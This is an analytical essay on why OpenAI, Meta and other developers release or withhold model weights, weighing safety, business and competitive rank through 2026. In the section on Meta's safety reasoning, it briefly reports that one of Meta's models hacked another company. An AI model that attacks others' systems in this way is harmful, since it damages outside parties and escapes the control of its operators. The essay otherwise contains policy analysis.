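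OpenAI first acted on the warning ten months later, with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

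The safety explanation is fairly convincing for GPT-2. OpenAI had no product that a free GPT-2 could undercut. It also withheld the finished model, which a spammer would need, but published the method, which is mainly what a rival laboratory would need. That choice fits the fear it described. OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

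But withholding the model also brought OpenAI attention, which was useful to a company about to look for investors. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm the following month. EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but took no position on whether it should have withheld the model. Altman told Stratechery in 2025 that he regretted some of the language and could see why people had called it hype, but that hype was not the intention. He said the model was probably safe, but that OpenAI had not known that at the time.

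OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. One factor it weighed was how soon others would build something similar. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. OpenAI noted that other developers had released larger language models before it released the full GPT-2.

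OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" (The Verge, 2019), but its research partners' findings were mixed. One group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk.

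This way of judging risk makes it hard to tell safety motives from competitive ones. Once other developers offer a comparable model, a laboratory does little to prevent misuse or protect its lead by withholding its own. A laboratory that cares only about danger may therefore act the same way as one that cares only about rank, keeping a model closed while it is unusual and releasing it once similar models are common.

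### Selling GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, a paid interface to GPT-3, but did not release the model's weights. In a later comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described GPT-3 as much more capable than any previous language model on every benchmark, so by its own account OpenAI was leading at the time.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used them anyway. And OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the interface, but could not take back a model that people had downloaded.

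The second reason explains why OpenAI offered an interface, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have offered both. The other two are reasons to keep the weights private. OpenAI approved each customer, reviewed their applications before launch and banned uses such as spam and harassment, so selling access also gave it some control over misuse. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) was more sceptical, pointing out that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and was now charging for a more powerful model.

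OpenAI still published a long paper on how it had built GPT-3, including the model's size and the make-up of its training data. A company trying above all to protect a technical lead would probably have kept those details secret. The decision looks more like that of a company that needed something to sell, and Microsoft's investment the year before had increased the pressure to do so.

### Whisper and GPT-4

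In September 2022 OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI listed Whisper among its "state-of-the-art" models with open weights, along with CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with descriptions. These releases are evidence against the idea that OpenAI withholds every model that puts it ahead. Whisper was strong in its field, but it was harder to misuse than a text generator and did not compete with the language models OpenAI was selling. OpenAI's rank alone therefore can't explain the release, but safety and business reasons both can.

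Willison documents an email that Altman sent the board a few days later, suggesting that OpenAI open a GPT-3-level model that anyone could run at home. OpenAI had cited misuse when it closed GPT-3 two years earlier, but Altman's suggestion makes it unlikely that he still thought such a model very dangerous. OpenAI still kept GPT-3's weights private.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI had a large lead at the time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from another developer. On a test of writing short programs, the corresponding scores were 67.0% and 26.2%.

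The next day, Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent in an interview that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

His ranking is unusually good evidence because safety would have been the more flattering answer. It also fits what OpenAI withheld, such as GPT-4's parameter count, which would help a rival trying to build the same thing but would be of no use to a spammer. The count could also help someone reckless enough to build a dangerous model, which was Sutskever's worry in 2016, so the safety reason still has some force.

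*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on what they disclosed about their main models. OpenAI met all the criteria on GPT-4's capabilities, but only 20% of those on data and 14% on computing power. It thus disclosed what showed its lead but little that would help others catch up. However, it also tied with Meta for the highest scores on risks (57%) and on measures to reduce them (60%). Bostrom's argument about openness implies that a leader worried about danger should keep publishing its safety work, and to some extent OpenAI did.

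Legal risk and money could also explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed. Developers were already facing lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI kept its data secret for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters, but did not answer when asked whether the data was free of pirated material. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers said Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to keep GPT-4 closed even if a rival had matched it.

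### After DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at step-by-step reasoning. Less than two weeks later, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. In the full answer, which Willison reproduces, Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was not its highest priority.

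The timing suggests that competition prompted the change. A free rival had come much closer to OpenAI without overtaking it. In his interview with Stratechery that March, Altman called DeepSeek a "good wake-up call". He thought its popularity came mostly from offering a frontier model for free and showing users the model's reasoning, and he drew a lesson about what OpenAI should give its own free users. When asked whether OpenAI should respond by making its models freely available too, he said he thought it should.

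Altman's other answers support two rival explanations. He said OpenAI had been "too conservative in the past" about safety and that AI would now spread everywhere whatever OpenAI did. He also said a website with a billion daily users would be worth more in five years than the best model, and all but the most advanced models would soon become commodities. If he was right, OpenAI had less to lose by giving away a second-rank model, because ChatGPT's users and subscriptions mattered more. His view of the danger and OpenAI's source of income had both changed at about the same time as a competitor closed in.

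OpenAI announced its plan at the end of March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). On 5 August it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under a licence that allows almost any use, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Before the release, OpenAI deliberately trained the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI had recommended testing open models this way in its 2024 comment to the government, so it was following a safety standard it had set before DeepSeek put pressure on it.

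According to Heath's *OpenAI releases a free GPT model that can run on your laptop*, the larger model performed about as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI was then selling. Giving it away was therefore a real concession, but a brief one, because GPT-5 followed within days and scored 9.2 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That gap was slightly larger than the average of 8 points between the best open and closed models reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

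OpenAI did not release the training data for gpt-oss, and Fortune (2025) noted that the methods behind the company's most advanced models also remained secret. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights but withheld most of the method, roughly the opposite of what it did in February 2019, when it published GPT-2's method and withheld the weights. Withholding the weights makes a model harder to misuse, and withholding the method makes it harder for other laboratories to copy. OpenAI seems to have become less worried about misuse, at least at this level of capability, and more worried about rivals.

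### What OpenAI has opened since gpt-oss

In October 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the same models that checks text against a content policy. But between July and early November 2026 it announced GPT-5.6, several GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, a voice model and an image generator, all without open weights. It also did not sign an industry letter supporting open weights that July. In August it was still using gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, to test its own AI chip, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

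OpenAI now has a stronger safety reason for keeping its flagship closed than in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but users could remove them if they had the weights. A company trailing its rivals would have the same reason to keep such a model closed.

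Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that OpenAI released the model in July only after the Trump administration had reviewed it, and that it was the first American frontier model to undergo such a review. Government review may now discourage OpenAI from opening its most powerful models, but it cannot explain why the company began closing them six years earlier.

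### When safety and competition point in different directions

OpenAI had both safety and competitive reasons to keep the weights of most of its flagship models private. Its older models are a better test of whether those reasons explain its decisions. After releasing the stronger gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can hardly have kept GPT-4's weights private because the model was too capable, and releasing them would not have lost it a lead. It may have seen no benefit in publishing an outdated model that is expensive to run, or it may have worried about revealing its methods or inviting copyright claims.

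In its 2024 comment to the government, OpenAI wrote that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky", and that the loss of safeguards in open models had "limited consequences" for the time being. It was still keeping its best models closed, and it had some safety reason to do so. Working with Microsoft, it had cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models themselves. But a risk that OpenAI considered limited seems too small to fully explain the policy, especially since Sutskever had said that competition mattered more.

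The evidence also counts against a strict version of the claim that openness follows rank. By early April 2026, OpenAI had lost the large lead it held in 2023 and was roughly level with Google, but it had not opened its flagship model in response. OpenAI has not yet trailed badly, however, so it is unknown what it would do in that position.

GPT-5 is perhaps the most useful case. If the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, people can now download models stronger than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. Releasing GPT-5's weights would then add little danger, by the reasoning OpenAI used for GPT-2. OpenAI would not lose its lead either, since newer models have surpassed GPT-5. But a free GPT-5 could take customers from the cheaper models that OpenAI sells, and its weights could reveal techniques that the company still uses. OpenAI therefore seems more likely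 to be withholding the weights to protect its business than to protect the public.

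## Meta's moves between open and closed models, 2023 to 2026

Meta's record is more varied than OpenAI's. Meta has sometimes given its best model away and sometimes withheld it, and it has been both close to the leaders and far behind them. It changed direction several times between April 2025 and October 2026, so its record is the best available test of whether a lab's openness changes with its rank.

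The table shows Meta's decisions alongside its standing on the Artificial Analysis index. The figures for Llama 4 and the first Muse model come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), and the rest come from reports on later launches. The last column ranks developers, so a company with the three highest-scoring models takes only one place.

| Date | Meta's decision | Score of Meta's best model | Best rival's score | Meta's place |
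|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Gives Llama's weights to researchers who apply | No usable score | – | – |
| July 2023 | Releases Llama 2's weights | No usable score | – | – |
| July 2024 | Releases Llama 3.1's weights; Zuckerberg's letter | No usable score | – | – |
| April 2025 | Releases Llama 4's weights | 18 | – | Well behind |
| July 2025 | Says it will be careful about what it opens | 18 (Llama 4) | – | Well behind |
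| 8 April 2026 | Keeps Muse Spark closed | 52 | 57 | Fourth |
| July 2026 | Sells access to Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | Joint fourth |
| 10 August 2026 | Releases Muse Glimmer's weights; promises those of Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 (Muse Spark 1.2) | 61 | Joint fourth |
| 2 September 2026 | Launches Muse Spark 1.3, weights undecided | 61 | 66 | Joint second |
| 12 October 2026 | Keeps Muse Wonder closed | 56 | 58 | Second |
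| 15 October 2026 | Releases Muse Spark Open's weights | 56 (Muse Wonder Full) | 58 | Second |

Rankings are a better guide than scores, because Artificial Analysis kept revising its index. The first Muse Spark scored 52 in April, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) lists the same model at 43. The Muse Spark 1.2 model gained 2.7 points the day after that report, when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it grades answers. The only evidence of Llama's rank in its first two years is what Zuckerberg said at the time and SemiAnalysis's comparison for 2023, which put Llama 2 far behind the best model.

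### What the July 2024 letter promised

Zuckerberg published his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued partly from principle. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his view that open source would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from being held by a few companies. But Zuckerberg also explained why openness suited Meta, and each of those reasons depended on circumstances that could change.

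Zuckerberg gave competition as one reason for open sourcing Meta's models. He expected it to stay fierce, so Meta would not be "giving away a massive advantage" to its closest rivals by opening any one model. The technology writer Siegler, who quoted the passage, thought this was a good point about the race at the time but expected the race to slow down eventually. The argument works for a company that trails or leads narrowly, but it would become a reason for Meta to close its models if it ever had a large lead.

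Another reason was that Meta did not sell access to its models. Zuckerberg also pointed out that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres.

He wrote that Llama 3 was already competitive with the most advanced models, and that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. So he was promising openness while saying he expected to lead. This doesn't fit well with the view of the sceptics quoted by The Star that same week, who said Meta was open because it had come late.

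Zuckerberg may not have believed his own forecast. He had a reason to make it anyway, since developers are more likely to build on a model family they expect to stay near the top. Or he may have expected a narrow lead, in which case, by his own argument, Meta would still lose little by releasing its models openly, like the advertising lab in the earlier invented example.

The letter therefore fits the explanation based on Meta's business model better than the one based on its trailing position. Its reasoning also has a testable implication, that Meta would become less open if it built a large lead or started selling access to its models.

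Zuckerberg's letter described a strategy but did not commit Meta to anything. He wrote that Llama would become the industry standard by being competitive, efficient and "open generation after generation". According to Nolan, he also said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to open a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly. Zuckerberg, like OpenAI in its Charter, had announced an exception before he used it.

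### Llama 4 and the warning of July 2025

The prediction failed. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they scored 18 and 13 on the index. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that the training data contained answers to benchmark questions, which would have inflated the results Meta reported. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception among users and in independent rankings as middling.

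Meta then rebuilt its AI group. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. It also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

At the end of July, Zuckerberg published a short essay on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability and works for individuals. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits as widely as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

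Meta's rank at the time does not explain Zuckerberg's warning. Meta was well behind, and if openness simply followed rank, it should have stayed committed to openness. Zuckerberg may have been planning for the rank he hoped to reach with his new staff, but he had also expected to lead in 2024, when he promised to stay open. Since his hopes were much the same in both years, something else must explain the change in tone. He may have become more worried about powerful models, or less willing to give away work that now cost so much more.

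### A closed model from a company in fourth place

Meta released nothing comparable until 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. It was the first Meta model that Artificial Analysis recorded as closed, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta also did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data.

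Meta closed its best model, Muse Spark, while knowing that it trailed its competitors' models. Muse Spark scored 52, compared with 57 for both Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A Meta executive told Axios that the model did not set a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

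Meta closed its models while it was still behind the leaders, which is the clearest evidence against the claim that a company shares while it is behind and stops when it is ahead. Someone defending the claim could reply that Meta had come from far behind to within five points of the leaders, and may have closed its models because it could now see itself competing. But being near the front had not been enough to make Meta close its models in 2024, when Zuckerberg described Llama 3 as competitive with the most advanced models and Meta still gave the weights away.

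Meta had little lead to protect by withholding Muse Spark's weights. By the end of April, people could download the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, which both scored 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Meta may have been more concerned about protecting its methods. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta presented Muse Spark as proof that a redesigned architecture worked and planned to build larger models on it. Releasing the weights would have let rivals study the architecture Meta planned to use in its next models.

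Meta said from the start that it would not keep all its new models closed. Axios reported on launch day that the company planned to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models.

### The partial return in August

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor. It was Meta's first open release in 16 months. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the output of a larger model, Muse Spark.

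Meta gave away little capability by releasing Glimmer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scores it at 35, on a scale where Muse Spark 1.2 scores 57 and Qwen3.6 27B, a slightly smaller Chinese model with open weights, scores 38. But the licence was generous. Meta had released every earlier open model under its own Llama licence, and it released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with almost no limits on commercial use.

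More significantly, Meta promised that in the following weeks it would also open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. When Meta launched that model, it was only three points behind Kimi K3, the best open-weight model. If Meta had wanted credit for openness while giving away as little as possible, it could have stopped at Glimmer.

Meta's rank does not easily explain its return to open models. Rivals overtook Meta between its launches, but it ranked fourth among developers when it launched Muse Spark in April and joint fourth when it launched version 1.2 in August. Either something else had changed, or Meta was carrying out the plan it had announced in April.

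Alongside Glimmer, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay by Zuckerberg that argues for spreading superintelligence as widely as possible. He was more guarded about openness than in 2024, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that its new lab was running. He put more weight on making AI easy to use and free or cheap, which a company can do with a closed model. OpenAI had made a similar move when it argued that "open" meant sharing the benefits.

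Zuckerberg also makes an argument in the essay that is in tension with his 2024 letter. In the letter, he reasoned that competition was so close that a company gave up little by releasing a model. In the essay, he again described fierce competition, with rivals copying innovations within months, but concluded that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was writing about America's lead over other countries, but his reason, that people always want the most advanced models, applies just as well to one company's lead over another.

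In another passage, Zuckerberg describes leading labs training powerful models and keeping "them for themselves" as the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power. His worry was about a lab that alone can use a superintelligence, so the warning does not cover what Meta did with its own best models, though it may seem to. A company that sells access to its best model while withholding the weights lets others use it, but still controls who can do so and on what terms.

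### Two releases in one week

On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, which Artificial Analysis scored at 61. A stronger version, limited to Meta's partners, scored 62, behind only models from Anthropic (*Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models" (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3 but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Within a month of the August essay, Meta had a model at the frontier and was no longer promising to open its best one.

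Muse Wonder followed on 12 October in two versions, both closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them the company's most capable models. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports that the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.

Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not say which version of Muse Spark it came from. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training, and the file name of the announcement's header image includes "muse-spark-1-2". Lambert ranks it as easily the strongest American open model, but behind the Chinese models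 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

Meta thus seems to have kept its August promise, although the "coming weeks" mentioned in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, an interview published with the essay, became more than nine weeks. Because of the delay, Meta gave up much less by keeping the promise. Muse Spark 1.2 was the best model Meta offered in August, but by mid-October Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Meta had kept the weights of version 1.2 to itself for about ten weeks, slightly longer than the lead Zuckerberg had called incredibly valuable.

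Meta closed its stronger model and opened its weaker one within three days this week. A company worried about danger, one protecting its sales and one protecting its rank would all have done the same, so these two decisions don't show which motive Meta had. Less conspicuous decisions, such as the terms of the licence and how Meta treated its cheaper models, distinguish between these motives.

### The terms of the Muse licence

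Meta describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use Muse Spark Open for free. Lambert summarises the main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta.
- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
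- The conditions also cover the model's output and any models derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use the output to train other models.

The revenue limit is much stricter than the one in the Llama licence, which exempted companies with fewer than 700 million users. Few companies have that many users, but many earn $20 million a month. Lambert explains that other developers of open models use such limits to negotiate a share of what hosting companies earn by selling access. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, so the model may be more open in practice than its terms suggest.

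Meta's terms became tighter as its models became stronger. Glimmer came with almost no conditions, Muse Spark Open came with commercial ones, and Muse Wonder stayed closed. This pattern suggests that Meta was thinking about revenue when deciding how open to make each model. A company concerned only about misuse would care about how its models were used, but would have no reason to ask customers for a separate agreement because of their size.

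### Was it about safety?

Wang gave safety as one reason for the October decisions. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang told Bloomberg Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. The meaning of "performance" is unclear here, but it could refer to protecting Meta's advantage.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional training to resist misuse, since people can run it without the filters Meta uses on its own servers. The company also tested the model against its framework for the most severe risks and reported that it met the thresholds for release. In his August essay, Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them.

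Meta's record does not fit a fixed view of how much capability is dangerous, however. Meta withheld the weights of the first Muse Spark in April and released those of a stronger model in October. On the scale that Artificial Analysis used in early August, the first Muse Spark scores 43 and version 1.2 scores 54, and Lambert estimates that the extra safety training lowered the score by about one point. OpenAI similarly released the weights of gpt-oss-120b after withholding those of the weaker GPT-4. Meta could answer that it needed those months to learn how to make an open version safe, which would explain a delay in opening a model of that strength.

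Zuckerberg's statements make safety a less convincing reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed. He told Axios in August that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people discussed. In the essay, he argued that wide access to strong hacking tools would make systems more secure in the long run. He wanted labs to keep reducing the risk from biological weapons, but proposed changing strategy if harmful examples began to appear. He had sounded more cautious in July 2025, when Meta's models were much weaker.

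Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Meta still released Glimmer and promised the weights of a much stronger model on the same day, though the incident may have contributed to the extra safety training.

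### Was it about selling access?

The 2024 letter gave Meta's lack of a paid service as a reason for openness. That reason no longer applied from July 2026, when Meta opened the Meta Model API, its first paid access to its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The same month, Quartz (2026) reported that Meta was exploring a cloud business that would sell its models and computing capacity to outside developers.

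Meta was already preparing to sell access at the time of the closure, so the gap of about three months before the paid service doesn't rule out this explanation. When it launched Muse Spark in April, it offered selected partners a preview of the API and told Artificial Analysis that it expected to open access to it soon. If it had released the weights that month, any hosting company could have offered the same model before Meta did.

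Meta's commercial interest in its best models then grew. It charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) for Muse Spark 1.1 through 1.3, and charges $4 for Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder Full is available to subscribers of Meta's coding tool, and Meta said Muse Wonder would power its personal agent, initially for subscribers. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes such subscriptions as a possible return on Meta's heavy spending on AI.

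Muse Ember, which Meta launched in November, helps separate the effect of sales from that of rank. It scores 36 on a revised version of the index, eight points below Muse Wonder and level with Anthropic's low-cost model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If Meta's rule were to close its strongest model and open the weaker ones, Ember would be a natural candidate for open release. But *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists only Meta's API and its coding tool as ways to use it. Ember costs about a third as much per task as Claude Haiku 5.5, so its price is its main attraction, and Meta would lose that business if other companies could host it more cheaply. Ember is only one model, though, and Meta may still open it.

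The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 is harder to explain by sales, because Meta was already charging for the model and had no other model as good to sell. The licence limits the loss, since large companies cannot simply host the model and keep the revenue. Meta also earns most of its money elsewhere, so it can afford to lose some access fees in return for developers' goodwill or political support. Business interests therefore better explain why Meta stopped opening its best models at launch than why it opened anything later.

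### Was it about new leadership?

Wang took over Meta's AI work in June 2025, Zuckerberg gave his warning the following month, and the new team's first model was closed. The timing suggests that the team, which Meta assembled at great expense after an open model failed, may well have seen openness as part of the old approach.

But Zuckerberg still had the final say. He wrote the 2024 letter, the 2025 warning and the 2026 essay, in which he acknowledges that Meta is controlled by its founder. Wang has overseen both open and closed releases, and he told Bloomberg that he expected open-source AI to dominate the sector. Wang's arrival may help explain the break with Llama, but not why Meta released open models again under the same leaders four months after Muse Spark.

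### Was it about China and Washington?

Competition from Chinese labs grew between April and August. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third among all models in July with a score of 57, six points above the version of Muse Spark that Meta had launched the week before. After that, Meta could openly release a model of similar strength without giving developers much they could not already download.

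An American company also had an opening in open models. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, Chinese companies would have more than 20 open models better than the best Western one. He has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Meta could therefore become the leading American supplier of open models by releasing a model that was no longer its best. Meta was trailing among open-model developers even though it stood second overall, so its rank depends partly on which rivals one counts.

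Competition from China cannot explain the whole sequence either. Free Chinese models had caught up with Muse Spark by the end of April, but Meta kept it closed. Meta acted on its plan only once there was also a political argument about the Chinese models.

Zuckerberg had begun to make that argument two weeks before the August releases. Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, set it out in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, the month in which other companies published an industry letter in support of open weights. In the essay he asked Washington for several things:

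- to avoid restricting foreign open models, and to make American ones better instead
- to reduce the limits on the data that American labs may use for training
- to protect distillation, the technique Meta had used for Glimmer
- to avoid policies that delay the release of American models, even by a month

An appeal of this kind is more persuasive from a company that has just released an open model. Nolan described the essay as part of a coordinated media campaign and thought Meta was probably hoping its openness would win support from users and the government. Lobbying is a good explanation for the date of the Glimmer release and perhaps for the promise about Muse Spark 1.2. It is a weaker explanation for why Meta wanted an open version at all, because the company had already announced in April that it did. Zuckerberg was also asking for changes that would help Meta's closed models, including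 faster construction of data centres and power plants.

European law probably mattered less. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, which would reward Meta for opening its models. But the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and Constantin expects frontier models to fall into that category. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the exemption also requires a genuinely free and open licence, and the commercial conditions on Muse Spark Open may disqualify it.

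### How much rank explains

Meta's record divides into two periods, and within each, changes in its rank made no visible difference to how it launched its best model. In the Llama years, it released the weights of its main models when it was plainly behind in 2023, competitive by its own account in 2024 and well behind again in 2025. Between April and October 2026, it launched every flagship without the weights, while its place at launch rose from fourth to second.

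Meta's policy changed sometime between the spring of 2025 and April 2026. Its rank was improving then, but the company was also hiring new leaders, spending far more and preparing to sell access to its models. Rank may have been part of the cause, but the plan to sell access is the more convincing main cause, since Zuckerberg had already said that Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell them.

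Meta's rank seems to have more influence on which older or smaller models it gives away. Both models it has opened since Llama 4 were, when released, weaker than a Chinese model already available to download and well behind Meta's own best. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. The pattern is not a firm rule, because by the same standard Meta could have opened the first Muse Spark at the end of April.

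Meta's decision on whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 could provide better evidence. Meta has since launched a stronger model and sells version 1.3 at a lower price. If it publishes the weights once free Chinese models clearly surpass version 1.3, that would suggest Meta judges each release by what rivals already offer. If it keeps them closed for as long as the model earns money, sales would be the better explanation. It is unknown what Meta would do if it fell far behind again, because every flagship it has launched since April 2026 scored within ten points of the best rival at the time.

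## Open and closed releases compared across developers

OpenAI and Meta are only two companies, and each had several reasons to change course at about the same time. If rank drives openness, other leading developers should also keep their best models closed, and the rest should release theirs openly. The market in September 2026 largely fit this pattern. Mozilla found that, of the ten highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index as of 1 September, the top four were closed and the next four were open. The pattern is much weaker within individual companies over time.

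### The ranking from September to December

In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model was 3 points behind the closed leader. On 27 October the gap widened to 12 points because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the tests.

The change mattered most for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Four days earlier it had scored 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. On the new version, Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46. Kimi did especially badly on a new set of scientific research tasks, passing 34% of them against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whether Moonshot had nearly caught up with the leaders in October therefore depends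 on which version of the index one trusts.

Closed models still led in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5. At least eight closed models were then ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other measures order the top models differently, but a closed model leads on all of them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), put GPT-6.2 Astra first, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had an earlier OpenAI model narrowly ahead of Anthropic's.

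On 1 December Amazon released the weights of a new model, Ergo. In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with 12 other models on 12 tests. Ergo beat every open model on Amazon's three private tests, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public ones.

### Thirteen developers

The table lists developers roughly by the strength of their best model. Scores are from the current Artificial Analysis index. For developers without a score there, the table uses other comparisons.

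| Developer | Standing of best model | Weights of best model | Main income | Earlier promise or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | Closed | Access and subscriptions | Closed since its first model in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Second | Closed; older and smaller models open | Access and subscriptions | Promised in 2015 to encourage publishing |
| Google | Third | Closed; small Gemma models open | Advertising | Closed flagships since 2023 |
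| Moonshot | 46 | Open | Access and subscriptions | Main models closed until 2025 |
| Meta | Close to Moonshot | Closed; weaker models open | Advertising | Zuckerberg's 2024 letter |
| xAI | 50 or below | Closed; older models open | Access and subscriptions; part of SpaceX | Musk's promises to open older models |
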